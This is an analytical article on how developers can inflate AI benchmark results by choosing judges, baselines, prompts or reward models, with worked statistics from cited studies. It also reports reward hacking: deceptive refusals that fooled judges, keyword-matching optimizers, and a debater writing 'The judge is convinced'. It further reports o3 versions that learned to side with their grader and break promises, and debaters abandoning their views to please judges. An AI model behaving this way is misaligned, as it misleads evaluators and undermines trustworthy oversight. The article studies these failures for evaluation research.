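The formula assumes that differences between judges follow a bell curve, and at least one large set of judges fits that assumption well. For 120 draws from a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest should be about 4.6 times the average gap between two draws. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, two combinations differed on average by 0.09 points in their sentiment ratings and 0.22 in their toxicity ratings. The largest differences were 0.43 and 1.08, or 4.8 and 4.9 times the average. The average toxicity difference of 0.22 points is therefore the right figure for an honest evaluator, but it greatly understates how far a shopper could move the result.

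All of this assumes that the developer sees the K verdicts before choosing a judge. If the developer has to choose in advance, using the judges' past records, the expected gain is multiplied by r, the correlation between those records and the new scores. Requiring developers to name the judge before the verdicts come in therefore limits shopping, but doesn't stop it unless past records fail to predict the new scores.

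### Shopping on noise

A developer can also gain from choosing among judges that don't differ. A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real difference. The chance that five independent tests all avoid this error is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so at least one gives a false positive 23% of the time. Results from judges that grade the same answers are not independent, which lowers the figure. It falls to about 17% if the five results correlate at 0.5 and each test counts only a difference in the developer's favor.

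In Yorke's three identical runs, a model scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 and ranked 11th, 7th and 11th. Reporting the best run rather than the average would have gained 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 that the formula predicts. A gain that small could change the model's rank here because several neighboring models were within about two points of one another. Scores are commonly this close even when models are graded with an answer key. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one model ranked just above another, and in 391 the lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

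More test questions reduce the gain from noise but not the gain from real differences between judges, so a large benchmark does not prevent evaluator shopping.

### A worked example with five models judging one another

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation test, ten times each. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The same five models then scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The study was designed to test ways of assigning judges, but its full table of scores also lets us calculate how much each developer could have gained by choosing the judge. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and the offsets in the last column are calculated from the scores.

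| Judge | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Llama | Qwen | Judge offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9.88 ± 0.06 | 9.71 ± 0.11 | 9.62 ± 0.12 | 8.58 ± 0.25 | 7.16 ± 0.27 | +0.77 |
| GPT | 8.20 ± 0.12 | 8.67 ± 0.12 | 7.91 ± 0.13 | 6.90 ± 0.20 | 6.09 ± 0.20 | −0.66 |
| Claude | 8.68 ± 0.10 | 8.49 ± 0.13 | 8.52 ± 0.13 | 7.26 ± 0.22 | 5.99 ± 0.23 | −0.43 |
| Llama | 8.98 ± 0.08 | 8.81 ± 0.11 | 9.06 ± 0.06 | 8.71 ± 0.11 | 8.39 ± 0.16 | +0.57 |
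| Qwen | 8.02 ± 0.16 | 7.91 ± 0.16 | 7.96 ± 0.17 | 7.87 ± 0.18 | 8.02 ± 0.15 | −0.26 |
| Panel average | 8.75 | 8.72 | 8.61 | 7.87 | 7.13 | |

Three systems come first outright under at least one judge. Gemini does when Gemini or Claude is the judge, GPT when GPT is the judge, and Claude when Llama is the judge. Qwen is last on the panel average but ties with Gemini for first when Qwen is the judge.

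GPT's developer would need one judge to pass a mark of 9 and another to beat Gemini. To pass the mark, it would have to pick Gemini, the most lenient of the five judges, which gives GPT 9.71. To beat Gemini, it would have to pick GPT itself, the strictest judge, which gives GPT only 8.67 but gives Gemini 8.20. Under each of the other four judges, GPT trails Gemini by 0.11 to 0.19 points.

Splitting GPT's score from its own judge into parts shows where the lead comes from:

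8.67 = 8.22 (overall average) + 0.50 (quality) − 0.66 (offset) + 0.61 (interaction)

Gemini's interaction with the same judge is 0.11. The difference of 0.50 turns a deficit of 0.03 on the panel average into a lead of 0.47.

Some of the first places are uncertain. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error.

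- GPT's lead of 0.47 under its own judgment is far outside its margin of 0.17.
- Gemini's lead of 0.17 over GPT under its own judgment is just outside its margin of about 0.13.
- Claude's lead of 0.08 over Gemini under the Llama judge is inside its margin of 0.10.
- Gemini's lead of 0.16 over Claude under the Claude judge is about equal to its margin.

The systems answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give narrower margins of error and might settle the last case. Even so, only GPT's developer could have chosen a judge that moved its system into first place with a lead that clearly isn't due to luck. Claude's developer could also have advertised a first place, but only by leaving out the margins of error.

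Qwen's scores range from 5.99 to 8.39 depending on the judge, so it stands to gain the most from evaluator shopping. The standard deviation of its five scores is 1.09, so the formula predicts a gain of 1.27 from reporting the best of them. The actual gain over the panel average is 1.26, though a match that close is partly luck. Across all five systems, the formula predicts an average gain of 0.93, and the actual average is 1.05.

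The formula is less accurate for GPT's lead over Gemini, predicting a gain of 0.33 when the actual gain is 0.50. Four of the judges nearly agree on the size of that lead, but the fifth, GPT itself, reports a much larger one. A developer whose own model is among the candidate judges may therefore be able to get a favorable result by choosing that model, without trying the others.

Qwen's tie for first may be mostly due to its weakness as a judge. It gave the five systems scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so it seems to have been nearly unable to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues call the tie consistent with strong self-preference, and Qwen's interaction with its own judge is +1.15, the largest in the table. But a judge that gave every system the same score would produce an interaction of +1.09 for Qwen, because equal scores hide that Qwen is worse. A developer with a weak system can therefore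 benefit about as much from an undiscerning judge as from a biased one.

Asking more questions would not have helped much. Zhu and colleagues estimate that when one randomly chosen judge scores one answer to each of the 80 questions, the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a system's result. They fitted their model to each system separately, so that figure combines the judge offset with the judge-system interaction. In the table, the offset accounts for about 61% of the variance between judges and the interaction for 39%. More than half of the interaction variance comes from disagreement about Qwen.

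### Why another benchmark gave a steadier order

The same five models also judged one another on MindEval, which simulates 50 mental health support sessions of ten turns each and scores them from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and safety. Four of the five judges ranked the models in the order Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen. The Qwen judge put GPT first.

Zhu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Criteria written for a specific field may leave less room for judges to favor their own style, and MindEval scores vary less between sessions. The second reason explains why repeating the evaluation would give the same result, but not why different judges would agree.

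The scores don't support the first reason well either. The typical interaction was 0.34 points on MindEval and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but it was larger on MindEval as a share of the scale's width (8% against 5%). Claude's interaction with its own judge was +0.80, the largest in either table relative to the scale. This may partly reflect real merit, since three other judges also put Claude first.

A simpler explanation is that the systems were further apart. Claude led GPT by 0.50 points on the panel average, while on MT-Bench only 0.14 points separated the top three systems. Where the MindEval systems were close, the agreement may be partly luck. GPT's lead over Gemini was within the margin of error under three of the four judges that gave the same order.

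In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had AI judges rate answers from the Arena-Hard benchmark on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five ratings left 26% of the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and as much as 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Some of this may be legitimate, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the topic, and the test would count weights that change from question to question as unexplained. Still, when a verdict doesn't follow from the stated criteria, the judge's own preferences have plenty of room to affect it.

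Agreement among four of five judges also protects less than it seems to, because someone shopping for a result can use the fifth. With Qwen as the judge, GPT leads Gemini by 0.14 points and Claude by 0.18, both just outside the margin of 0.12. Readers would have good reason to question that choice of judge, since Qwen is a small model that ranks last on both benchmarks.

Choosing the judge in advance would have been riskier. The five judges' offsets on MT-Bench and MindEval correlate at about 0.5, so a shopper relying on the MT-Bench record could expect roughly half the full gain from leniency. In this case the shopper would have done worse than that, because Gemini, the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, was slightly stricter than average on MindEval, with an offset of −0.16.

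### Prompts and comparison systems

A developer can get a similar effect without changing the judge model. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini under eight sets of instructions. With the default instructions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.5, slightly ahead of o3-mini. When the judge had to give only a verdict, without reasoning first, the score fell to 49.4, mostly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by a similar 4.0 points, while replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.2.

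The formula can overestimate the gain when scores form clusters. The eight scores form two, one around 53 and one just under 50, depending on whether the judge reasoned first. The formula predicts that the best score would beat the average by 2.9 points, but the actual difference is only 2.4, because a developer who has found the better cluster can gain little more by searching further.

In benchmarks that compare every system with one fixed baseline, choosing a weak baseline has much the same effect as choosing a lenient judge. It raises all win rates, which helps a developer who wants to announce a high win rate but not a developer who has to outrank a rival measured against the same baseline. The choice of baseline can also change how the systems rank, because system A may beat B and B may beat C without A beating C.

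*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* measured how much the choice of baseline affects the ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, about 866,000 comparisons in all. They then worked out the ranking that would result from using each model as the only baseline, and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes.

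The gap between the best and worst baselines, measured in Kendall's tau with the human ranking, was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When every pair was compared, without a baseline, the gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18. The choice of baseline therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, but there were 22 baselines and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options.

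The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the models that lost. Only 45% of comparisons distinguished between two given systems when o3 was the baseline, against 61% with o3-mini. With o3, an evaluator would need about 1,370 prompts, far more than the benchmark has, to reliably detect that one system wins 55% of the comparisons that distinguish the two. An extreme baseline therefore leaves more noise that an evaluator can exploit by choosing the judge, and it can make weak systems appear tied with better ones.

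These experiments measured how far a baseline moves the whole ranking from the human ranking. The results don't show how many places a particular developer could gain by choosing that baseline, which is what a shopper would want to know.

### Choosing who labels the data

Social scientists face a version of this problem when they use a language model to label texts and then test a hypothesis on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often some choice of model and prompt would give a researcher a wrong conclusion. They call any wrong conclusion that results from such a choice "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it.

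They collected 37 labeling tasks from published research, with human labels for comparison, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about them. One hypothesis was that the British Conservative Party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour's. For each hypothesis, they tested whether the two groups of texts differed at the 5% level, first with the human labels and then with labels from each of 18 models using five to seven prompts.

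| Wrong conclusion | Share of hypotheses where at least one model and prompt produced it |
|---|---|
| Finding a difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% |
| Missing a difference that the human labels show | 98.1% |
| Finding a significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

With only the seven best models, the first two figures were 69.7% and 68.1%.

The number of tries explains much of this. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. More worryingly, even a single combination was often wrong. With labels from GPT-4o, the tests found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, about five times the nominal 5%. Some of these may be real differences that the human labels didn't show. But with errors this frequent, a researcher who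 picks one model honestly still has a substantial chance of being wrong.

Here too, a bias can shift individual scores without much changing the comparison between them. A model that labels too many texts as right-wing, whichever party wrote them, inflates both parties' shares but leaves the difference between them roughly the same. It creates a false difference only if it mislabels one party's texts more than the other's, which is a form of interaction.

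A researcher has no such protection when the only goal is to estimate how common an opinion is. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labeled texts for their stance on abortion. It put the share opposed to abortion at 37.1% with a prompt that emphasized safety and at 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The reference labels gave 67.5%, so a researcher could have picked either prompt in good faith and been far off.

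That 17-point swing is compatible with the finding by Baumann and colleagues that the type of prompt and its level of detail accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical model explained. Their figure measures how much a type of prompt matters on average across many tasks, so it is of little use for estimating how far a shopper could move a result by picking the one prompt that happens to help in one case.

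### How common evaluator shopping is

No published study appears to have observed developers trying several judges and keeping the favorable one. The calculations above therefore show how far evaluator shopping could move a result, not how often it happens.

*GardenBench* (2026) cites earlier research on a related habit, in which developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out the others. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts McGreivy and Hakim's check of 76 papers that claimed to solve a class of equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. They found that 60 of the papers had underreported the baselines set by the standard methods. That is close to choosing a favorable comparison system, although an author can also end up with a weak baseline by not knowing the older method well enough.

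*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that 15 used judges from only one model family, including 10 that used only GPT models. This looks more like habit than evaluator shopping, but when a paper uses a single judge, readers can't see what other judges would have decided.

Someone could test for evaluator shopping by rerunning a large number of published results, each with the original judge and four comparable ones. If developers had chosen their judges without regard to the verdict, the published judge would be the most favorable of the five in about a fifth of cases. A much higher share would point to shopping. The study would need to exclude developers who used their own model as the judge, because they could get a favorable verdict without having looked for one.

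## Training and tuning toward a known judge

When a developer trains or tunes a system toward a known judge, its score may rise because its quality improved or because its outputs match that judge's particular preferences more closely, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

A system's score can rise without any improvement in the quality of its answers. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed that a system could top automatic leaderboards by giving the same reply to every request. Arena-Hard, one of the benchmarks they tested, now has a newer version with more prompts and newer judges, but models can still be trained to exploit it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the new version's creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which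 placed it above much stronger models. It had learned in training to decline requests in a way that judges wrongly rated as good answers.

### Picking the best of several answers

The mildest way to fit a system to a judge is best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged. The developer has the model write n answers to each request and submits the one the judge scores highest. The expected-maximum formula gives the resulting rise in the judge's score, with the n answers in place of the K judges.

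Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of the gain is real in the simplest case. If the judge's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves, then

real gain = gain in the judge's score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the judge's errors vary as much as the quality of the answers does, half of the gain in score is real. Selecting on this kind of error wastes effort but does not make the answers worse on average.

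A judge can look accurate and still be poor at picking the best of several answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would accept. But picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick.

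Most of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to one prompt, the correlation was 0.27. If scores follow bell curves, this is also the share of the possible improvement that selection captures, so a developer who had checked it would have expected to capture about 27%.

GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised the captured share from 21% to 61%, though some deliberately easy pairs inflated the result. The reference scores came with the data and may not match people's preferences.

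### Picking the best of several versions

A developer can also build several versions of a system and release the one with the highest score. Chatbot Arena has let developers do this in private, with human voters as the judge. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In their simulation, a developer who tested 20 versions could expect the best to score about 50 points higher than a single version would.

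They also ran two small trials on the site with models from Cohere, where several of the researchers worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

Arena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the site's former name, LMArena. They called the spread between versions in the simulation arbitrary. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. They also said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer may test privately if the site has capacity.

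The two estimates assume different amounts of variation between versions. By the expected-maximum formula, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5, which is close to what noise alone would produce with 3,000 votes each. Collecting new votes removes a gain that comes from noise, but not one that comes from picking the version voters really prefer. LMArena regards picking that version as a legitimate use of the site, and it is, as long as readers take the score as a measure of what voters like.

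LMArena also promised that if more than ten versions were being tested at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. A benchmark with fixed questions and an AI judge gets no new votes to correct its scores, so even gains that come from noise stay in the published score.

The versions may differ only in their prompts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by matching the judge's keywords, without making the work more precise. Nobody had told the optimizer that the judge was sensitive to keywords.

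Tuning a prompt with a judge can also produce real improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) checked its gains on 12 new tasks with a judge from a different model family. The gain was 0.129 under that judge and 0.069 under the judges from the original family. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger under the new judge, but there is no sign that the prompt was fitted to the original judges. The form of the feedback seems to have mattered, since gains carried over to new tasks when the optimizer received a separate rating for each aspect of the work, but performance on new tasks got worse when it received only an overall number.

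### Choosing training data that suits the judge

Training on new data changes what a system produces, whereas selection only chooses among outputs it can already produce. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but it improved little on other tasks.

LMArena replied that the result isn't evidence about scores on its own site, because Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions. The objection is fair, but the result still matters for benchmarks with AI judges. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from suiting the judge, because the added data also resembled the test questions.

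A developer can tune a model to the judge's preferences more directly by having the judge choose between pairs of answers and training the model on the ones it prefers. Training on text that the judge wrote has a similar effect, known as preference leakage.

Keeping the test questions secret makes this kind of tuning harder but may not be enough. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which developers adjust their spending in response to benchmark results. Withholding the questions and their weights narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few.

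### Building the judge into the system

A developer can also build the judge into the product, as search developers do when they use it to reorder results. Dietz (2026) stresses in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that the improvement is often real, and cites a test where human assessors rated the new order as better for several systems from a 2024 search competition.

Building a judge into a system weakens the case for letting that judge grade the system. Evaluators usually trust a judge because it agreed with people on an earlier set of systems, few of which contained it. As more systems adopt the judge, that evidence applies to fewer of the systems it grades. A system that contains the judge may be better than its predecessor and still have an inflated score.

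Dietz also suggests that once the best systems satisfy everything a judge checks, the judge will score them equally even if people can still tell them apart. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

Developers can tune to a whole panel of judges, and *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* adds that varying the judge's prompt doesn't change what the judge rates as good. Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments of the current systems in every round of evaluation, because developers can't build human assessors into a product. They can build in a reward model trained on human votes, but that model is another AI judge, and new human votes can expose its errors.

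### Training against the judge

In reinforcement learning, the system writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over thousands of steps, this process can find weaknesses in the judge that nobody knew about.

Gao and colleagues provided the classic measurement. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and called its score the true one. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimized a system against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed

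true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original system's. α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly overoptimization reduces that improvement. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the second d. The fall in the true score shows that the reward models' errors were more than unrelated noise, which would only have slowed the rise.

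Reward models that were larger or had more training data allowed higher true scores. But data helps slowly, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found. With M comparisons to train the reward model, and leaving out a factor for how many of them bear on a given prompt, the largest possible gain is roughly

σ × √(2 × min(KL divergence, ln M))

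where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers. This resembles the approximation for the best of several draws, because training amounts to picking the best answers from noisy comparisons. Raising M from 10,000 to a million lifts the ceiling by only about 22%, and training beyond a divergence of about ln M risks making the system worse.

The same rise and fall still appears in current training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on a separate medical test. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22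 points from its peak. Strictness alone can't explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout.

Randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, Claude's score still fell by 16 to 18 points.

A more accurate training judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Throughout training, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%, while with gpt-oss-120b it stayed between 15% and 21%. Developers still have a reason to use the weaker judge,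 because it is much cheaper to run.

Overall scores can miss serious damage. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" when unsure. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When tested on new questions, a Llama model trained with that judge refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, and got 94% of them right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

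To confirm the cause, they took the judge's verdicts from a more lenient setting and changed only those 12 by hand. Refusals rose from 5% with all 12 accepted to 90% with all 12 rejected. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall rate of refusals revealed the problem. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges shared the doubt.

### Models that side with their grader

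All of this can happen to a system that is unaware of the judge. A more capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

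Researchers trained two copies of each model version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that didn't care about the grader wouldn't side with it in both cases.

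| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though its strength varied by task. The models' behavior changed comparatively little over training when the documents set other parties, such as users and developers, against each other.

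The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it read any documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this might behave well only while it believes its grader rewards good behavior. It could also adapt to a judge during an evaluation, without further training, if it knew or guessed which judge would grade it. Højmark and colleagues didn't test that, and they studied intermediate versions that OpenAI never released.

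### Choosing a reward model as a form of shopping

Suppose a developer trains five versions of a system, each with a different reward model, and keeps the version that scores best on the benchmark. Its reward model may have improved the system most, or it may just be the one most like the benchmark's judge. In the second case, the developer has shopped for an evaluator without changing the official judge, and may not know it.

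The closest evidence comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, where gpt-oss-120b labeled the training data for smaller judges and later graded the systems trained with those judges. Some of the smaller judges learned only its scores, while others also learned to imitate its reasoning. On ordinary answers, the gap between the two kinds in agreement with gpt-oss-120b was much smaller after this training than before it.

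Systems trained with the score-only judges as reward models eventually scored worse when gpt-oss-120b judged them. Systems trained with the imitators scored very well, because they learned the deceptive refusals that also fooled GPT-4.1. A developer who chose the reward model by the final score would have picked an imitator and ended up with a system that was worse for users.

Developers have good reasons to choose reward models by the quality of the systems those models produce. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a reward model that scored better on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, produced noticeably worse systems than the judge the developers chose. But if developers measure that quality with the benchmark's own judge, even this sensible method can favor reward models that resemble that judge.

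The choice of training judge doesn't always matter much. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained systems with three different judges, and the systems were of comparable quality. One judge, a Claude Sonnet model, rewarded longer answers, so the system trained with it hit the length limit more often.

As a simple precaution, developers can use one judge to choose the reward model and a different judge to produce the reported result. To test whether a system leads because its reward model resembles the judge, a developer can train two systems, each with a different reward model, and have two unrelated judges grade both. If the first system leads only under the judge that resembles its reward model, the lead is probably due to fitting to that judge.

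### The transfer test

Researchers can find out how much of an improvement is real by measuring it again with evaluators that played no part in producing it. The versions of the system from before and after tuning both answer new questions, and the known judge, one or more unseen judges, and people compare the answers.

transfer share = gain under the new evaluator / gain under the known judge

Suppose the tuned system beats the original in 70% of comparisons under the known judge, 60% under unseen judges and 56% among people. The gains over an even 50% split are 20, 10 and 6 percentage points. So 50% of the gain under the known judge transfers to unseen judges, and 30% transfers to people.

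People's votes are noisy, which pulls every win rate toward 50%. Even a real improvement would therefore shrink, so it would be wrong to conclude that 70% of the improvement is fake. The test needs a control, such as a larger model that nobody tuned with the known judge but also beats the original 70% of the time under that judge.

| Evaluator | Tuned system's win rate | Transfer share | Larger model's win rate | Transfer share |
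|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known judge | 70% | | 70% | |
| Unseen judges | 60% | 50% | 68% | 90% |
| People | 56% | 30% | 62% | 60% |

A real improvement of this apparent size would gain 12 points among people. The tuned system gained 6, so about half of its apparent improvement is real. The unseen judges give a similar estimate: the system gained 10 points with them, compared with 18 with the known judge. Most of the fitting was therefore to the known judge's own preferences. If the unseen judges had preferred the tuned system almost as often as the known judge did, while people still preferred it 56% of the time, the fitting would have been to preferences that AI judges share.

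The human part of the test needs many votes. With 400 votes, the margin of error on the 56% is about 4.9 points, so the real gain could be between 1 and 11 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 votes.

Some published systems do well on partial versions of this test. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite grade the results. For the Qwen models, both graders ranked the new method above an alternative and the untrained model on every benchmark. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence than a transfer share, because most of the gain could disappear without changing the order.

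Fitting to the judge seems less of a problem when answers are short and factual. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), people checked 200 such answers, half from before training and half from after. None of the six judges tested had accepted an answer that the people considered wrong.

An unseen judge is a weak test if it follows the same instructions as the known one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge with the original model. Three unseen judges using the training rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91), which explains the reversal. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so training taught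 the model to include more content, whether or not it was correct.

Changing both the judge and its instructions still leaves the tastes that AI judges share, as the refusals that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 show. Only people can test for those, and a developer can involve them before tuning begins. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the gain that people will see from a sample, such as 300 answers, that several people have each rated. Their formula is

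human gain ≈ A × d + B × d²

where d is the same distance as in Gao and colleagues' formula. A measures how well the judge's scores track the human ratings, and B shows whether the gain speeds up or levels off as selection gets stronger. The forecasts beat simpler ones on summaries, translations and stories, but Choi and colleagues checked them only up to a KL divergence of 0.10. Picking the better of two answers already gives a divergence of about 0.19 if the judge never ties. In their one trial with actual training, the system gained about half of what the idealized calculation gave.

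## Debates in which the parties know or pick the judge

A system can learn a judge's preferences from thousands of graded answers in training. If it knows who the judge is, it can also adapt to the judge within a single argument. But in an AI debate, the other side can adapt too, and can object to the choice of judge.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AIs argue before a weaker judge, which can be a person or a model. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

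Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They typically have the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where nobody points out the flaws in a persuasive answer.

Debate and consultancy both depend on the judge's leanings. A judge may favor one debater, for example because of that debater's style, or may favor one answer before hearing any arguments. If the judge in a consultancy already leans toward the consultant's answer, nobody argues the other side. In a debate the opponent does, but this helps only if the judge weighs the rebuttals fairly.

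Extra rebuttals can partly make up for a poor judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened the judge of a debate but let the first speaker answer its opponent, and accuracy came close to that of the stronger judge without the extra turn. In the same study, an AI trained to argue alone learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced".

### How debaters adapt to a judge they know

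In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters would abandon their own views to suit a judge. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their opinions on 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently, even when the wording changed.

Before each consultancy, and before each debate in which the speakers took turns, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers had written the description to conflict with the model's own view. For example, one model that put duty above retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice.

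All four models switched sides much more often with such a description than without one. Having an opponent had no consistent effect. Claude and Gemini switched more often as consultants, and the two OpenAI models switched more often as debaters.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate and consultancy, rather than the judge in the description. It had no persona and was instructed to be objective, so the experiment can't show whether switching sides to suit a judge wins debates.

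Models won more often when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder, but the judge may have shared those views. Even when the models defending each side changed, the judge chose the same side of a question in 77.7% of consultancies, 85.9% of debates in which the speakers took turns, and 84.5% of debates in which they wrote simultaneously.

If these figures are the average share of trials won by the more successful side, a judge that tossed a coin would produce 64%, 61% and 58%, because one side usually gets ahead by luck. The actual judge was far more consistent. Its consistency is not necessarily bias, since some of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should lie about certifications, have an obvious answer.

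Debaters can also adapt their rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a known weakness in human judgment: anchoring the reader on an early piece of information, arguing with logical fallacies, using jargon, or writing longer arguments.

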